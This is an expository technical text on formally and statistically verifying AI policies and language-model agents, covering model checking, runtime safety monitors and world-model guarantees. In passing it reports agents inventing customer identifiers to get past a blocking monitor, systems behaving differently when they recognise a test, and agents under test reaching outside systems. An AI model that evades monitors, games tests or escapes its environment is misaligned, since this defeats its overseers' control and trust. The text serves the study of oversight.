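Statistical model checking estimates a probability from simulated runs. It needs only a simulator, so it works on unmodified recurrent networks and language models. If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299 this is just below 0.05, so 299 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

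| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

The number of simulated runs needed to bound a failure rate doesn't depend on the size of the model, whereas the work of building a chain does. The million network queries used for the 10 × 10 collision grid would be enough for 10,000 simulated runs of 100 steps, which can support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. For rarer failures, building the chain takes fewer queries than simulation.

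The test also rejects many policies that meet the requirement. A policy with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 0.22 probability of completing 299 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure would reject fewer of these policies, but the test would then need 473 runs.

The confidence level holds only if the runs are independent, start from the situations in which the policy will be used, and use a network that no longer changes. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance and count every test. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs passes by luck about one time in 20, so a team that keeps retraining and retesting such policies has a better than even chance of a pass within 14 attempts.

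Requirements without a time limit are harder to test because every simulated run must end. A robot that has an accident with probability 10^(−6) at every step is certain to have one eventually, but it has a probability of about 0.84 of completing 299 runs of 600 steps without one. The test result is valid for runs of 600 steps and gives almost no information about longer ones.

To draw conclusions about an unlimited run, the tester needs some knowledge of the model. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) describes the first statistical method for unbounded reachability in general MDPs. The method covers all policies at once and needs upper limits on the number of states and of actions per state, and a lower limit on the smallest transition probability. It returns a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of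 reaching a target, both correct with a probability the user chooses. The reported experiments cover only a related algorithm that is given the whole model.

For a fixed policy, how long a run may stay undecided depends on the number of states and the smallest transition probability. In a chain with n states whose smallest nonzero transition probability is p, a run that can still reach the bad state does so within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. With 20 states and p = 0.1, this bound is 10^(−20), so in the worst case a run must last about 10²⁰ steps before it is safe to stop. If the policy is a recurrent network, each combination of state and memory value counts as a separate state, so n is too large for the bound to be useful. A tester can avoid the problem by setting a time limit in the requirement, such as the robot's battery life, and simulating every run to that limit.

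Brázdil and colleagues name rare events as one of the main difficulties of any simulation-based method. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making failures more frequent in the simulator and weighting each run to correct for the change. To compute the weights, the tester needs the true transition probabilities along each run, so a simulator that only returns the next state isn't enough.

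## Verification of language-model agents and what the theorems say about it

A model checker can verify a language model's decisions like any other network's, since it needs only the action the policy picks in each reachable state. Researchers have done this for small tasks, with a fixed prompt and no memory. For an agent that browses the web, runs code and carries a long context, a list of states is rarely available. Work on such agents mostly relies on Markov chains learned from recorded runs, monitors that intervene during a run, and checks of the software around the language model.

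### Exact results on three small tasks

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the COOL-MC tool to language-model policies. In these policies, an encoder turns the state into a prompt, a language model answers it, and a parser extracts an action from the answer.

The experiments tested five open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each task had one bad event, and the model checker Storm computed its exact probability. Networks trained by reinforcement learning were the comparison.

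| Task | Bad event | Language models | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Running out of fuel | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Falling into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock market | Losing all money and stocks | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one, no result for one | 0 |

Mistral 7B's zero risk on Frozen Lake is hardly a success. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is consistent with a policy that moves up in every state. Such an agent slides along the top row forever and never reaches the Frisbee. The minimum risk of 3/17 for this task holds only for policies that end every run at the Frisbee or in the water, so a policy that never finishes can have a lower risk.

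The taxi results are hard to compare too. The prompt gave the language models only their position and fuel level and told them to reach the gas station, while the trained network also had to carry passengers. The parser rejected two of DeepSeek-R1's answers and a default action replaced them, so the policy with a risk of 0 came partly from the parser.

Querying the language models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market model. Llama 3.2 needed about a second per state on the stock market model. At these speeds, querying every state of a million-state chain, such as the one for the 10 × 10 collision grid, would take 28 years with DeepSeek-R1 and 11 days with Llama.

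Gross and colleagues state several limits. Someone must supply the environment as an MDP in PRISM's language, with a manageable number of states. The policy has no memory, so each prompt describes only the current state. The model must also give the same answer to the same prompt every time, which they enforced by fixing random seeds. Deployed models usually sample their answers, so an exact check would need the probability of each action, which the software running the models did not provide. Rephrasing one sentence of the prompt may also change an action, and therefore the Markov chain being checked and the result.

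Stronger language models may do better. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used a model checker to supply the correct answers to questions about seven MDPs, such as which action is best in a given state. A reasoning model passed 85 per cent of the tests and a mid-size model passed 70 per cent, but a one-billion-parameter model did worse than random guessing. Gross and Spieker caution that a model that names the best action in the tested states may still miss the target when it has to act through a whole run.

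### A Markov chain learned from recorded runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that needs no written model of the environment:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least ten minutes". Each combination of answers is an abstract state.
2. The program records runs of the agent and counts how often each abstract state follows another. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that transitions missing from the data don't get probability 0. If a state occurs 30 times and has four possible successors, a successor that never appeared gets probability 1/34.
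3. PRISM computes, for each abstract state, the probability that the run stays safe from there on.
4. During a new run, the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. It either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The learned chain combines the agent with its environment, so the monitor works whether or not the language model samples its answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

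| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn when the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop when it is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop when it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning at 0.9 does better than stopping at 0.5 on both measures. Stopping at 0.9 prevents most unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completes only about one task in ten.

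The monitor was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. Three of these warnings came less than a second ahead, and the earliest came 15.84 seconds ahead. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 100 per cent, so warnings at that threshold cannot distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

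The statistical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the learned probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing this for only the property that the monitor checks requires between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving scenarios. A stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs in the household tasks. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario, which they say is too few to certify the learned models. Their results are evidence that the warnings were useful in these scenarios, but the probabilities behind the warnings have no proven accuracy.

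The stronger guarantee is impractical for driving. The car stays in the same abstract state with probability above 0.999 per step, and transitions between states have probabilities below 10^(−5). The outcome depends on the ratio of tiny probabilities, as with the machine that finishes or breaks down with probability 10^(−7), and estimating that ratio takes an enormous number of observations.

A poor choice of conditions causes an error that more data would not fix, and Wang and colleagues note that their bounds don't cover it. In the stove example, an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same abstract state. Suppose half of all absences last two minutes and the other half exceed the limit. After three minutes a violation is certain, but the learned chain still gives a probability of 0.5, however many runs it is based on.

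The recorded runs also come from an agent without a monitor. Once the monitor adds a warning to the prompt, the agent may behave in ways the chain doesn't describe.

### Four assumptions and a deployed agent

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic tasks may take hundreds. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims in this literature, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. The theorems assume finite known states, a fixed policy, a stated property and, in some cases, a bounded horizon, and deployed agents fit each of these assumptions poorly.

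**Finite, known states.** If a certifier can list the states of the environment and the values of the agent's memory, it can check the agent in time polynomial in the number of state-memory pairs. A language-model agent's memory is its context, which contains every tool result so far. If an agent makes 20 tool calls, each of which can return one of three results, there are up to 1.7 billion contexts in which it may have to choose an action. Building the Markov chain requires querying the agent in each one, which would take 55 years at one second per query. If a tool returns free text, such as a web page, there are too many possible results even to list. The certifier then has to estimate the risk from simulated runs instead of computing it exactly.

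A certifier can also verify the software around a language model while allowing the model to make any choice. Suppose a payment program makes a transfer only after a person has entered an approval code that the agent can't obtain. A model of this program may have only a few dozen states, and a bound that holds for all policies covers every prompt, every sampled answer and every later update. Dantas and colleagues describe one such tool, AgentProof, which checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It found that 55 per cent of the 18 workflows it examined failed a rule about human approval. These proofs cover only harms that the surrounding software can block.

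The policy of a language-model agent includes the weights, the prompt, the parser and the sampling settings. While all of these stay fixed, the certifier analyses one induced Markov chain. If any of them changes, the result for the old policy no longer applies, and only a bound that covers all policies still holds. Notes that the agent saves from one task to the next are part of its memory, so a certifier who ignores them verifies a different policy.

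Other agents in the same environment need fixed policies too. Five agents with 1,000 states each have up to 10¹⁵ joint states. If the other agents' policies are unknown and each agent sees only part of the situation, the model becomes a game with partial observation. Most questions about probabilities in such games are undecidable. The two multi-agent studies in the survey avoid this by merging all agents into a single automaton.

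Model checking requires a formally stated property, which someone has to write. It is easy to express "transfers money without approval" as a set of states, but not "misleads the customer". Language models are unreliable at translating English into formal specifications. On one benchmark, 96.1 per cent of the planning problems that GPT-4o wrote from English descriptions were formally valid, but only 24.8 per cent had the intended meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent on the latter measure. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof does not show that the agent meets the intended requirement.

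A property may also be correct but too narrow. In one study of customer-service agents, which tested only two open models, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. Like Mistral's policy on the ice, this result illustrates why a certifier needs to require that an agent finish the task as well as avoid harm.

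If an agent can make at most 50 tool calls and each call has finitely many possible results, only finitely many histories can occur. Verification is then decidable even if the agent has unlimited storage, as long as it always answers in finite time. Without a limit on calls, an agent that writes to ever-growing files could simulate a two-counter machine, so no algorithm can verify all such agents.

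The limit has to cover the agent's effects as well as its actions. If the agent schedules a script to run every night, the script continues after the agent's last tool call. The certifier must include the script in the model or make sure something deletes it.

### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. It proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof or a sound bound relative to the world model. In a small example, the world model is an MDP, the specification is a PCTL formula and the verifier is Storm.

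They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss failures, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, and attackers will look for inputs the testers didn't try. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the main objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately, by saying that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets a requirement in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.99 over 100 steps, 0.90 over 1,000 and 0.37 over 10,000.

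The value of ε is hard to justify because it depends on what the agent does. A gap in a firewall hardly matters for an agent that would run into it once in a million steps, but an agent that searches for a way out may find it in every run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems, so a model of the intended test environment would have lacked the transitions that mattered most. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate these effects where feasible, but a model checker can't detect a transition missing from its input.

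People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so one proposal is to include a whole set of possible behaviours in the model and have the verifier check all of them. The results for opponents and uncertain probabilities then apply, with the same drawback that a larger set makes the verifier more likely to reject a system that would have been safe in practice.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated plans only if accurate world models were possible. The argument is plausible for predictive models, but the agent's knowledge may be spread over billions of weights in a form no auditor can read. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

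Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is true, but testing and proof rely on different assumptions. Testing in the real environment can expose transitions that nobody thought to model, though it may never trigger the rare ones, while a proof covers rare events only if the model includes them.

### The argument from undecidability

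Undecidability does not by itself rule out guaranteed safety, even though the real world is surely no simpler than a POMDP. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy exceeds a given risk when the search covers all policies and has no time limit. The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose checks one given system, and the question is decidable for a fixed policy and a bounded horizon.

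The theorem also leaves room for methods that don't answer every case. A verifier may fail to find a proof for many systems and still be useful, because the developer can refuse to deploy those systems or redesign them until the verifier finds a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a bound that is too high only overstates the risk.

Undecidability is relevant when a guarantee must cover every future version of an agent that sees only part of its environment and runs without a time limit, because no algorithm can approximate the worst-case risk in all such models. It is also relevant when a fixed agent faces an attacker with a partial view. In both cases, a certifier can make the problem solvable by assuming that the agent or the attacker sees everything, but the resulting bound on risk may be much too high.

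Critics have a better theoretical argument based on complexity. When an environment has a compact description, as software does, known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case even to check a fixed policy. Neither argument supports the claim that the world model is the weak part, because the theorems assume that the model is given and exactly right. Evidence for that claim has to come from comparing world models with what agents actually do.

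This affects what a verification result can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases with quantitative guarantees, which may rest on tests, theory or both. They cite Anthropic's 2023 framework, which ties precautions to a system's capabilities. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since February 2026 is built on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

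A proof that a payment program never makes a transfer without approval could go into such a report unchanged, along with the assumptions about the program and its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similarly narrow targets for the near term, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A claim that a general-purpose agent will never harm a user is much harder to prove, because the proof would need a formal definition of harm and a model of everything the agent's output might lead people to do.
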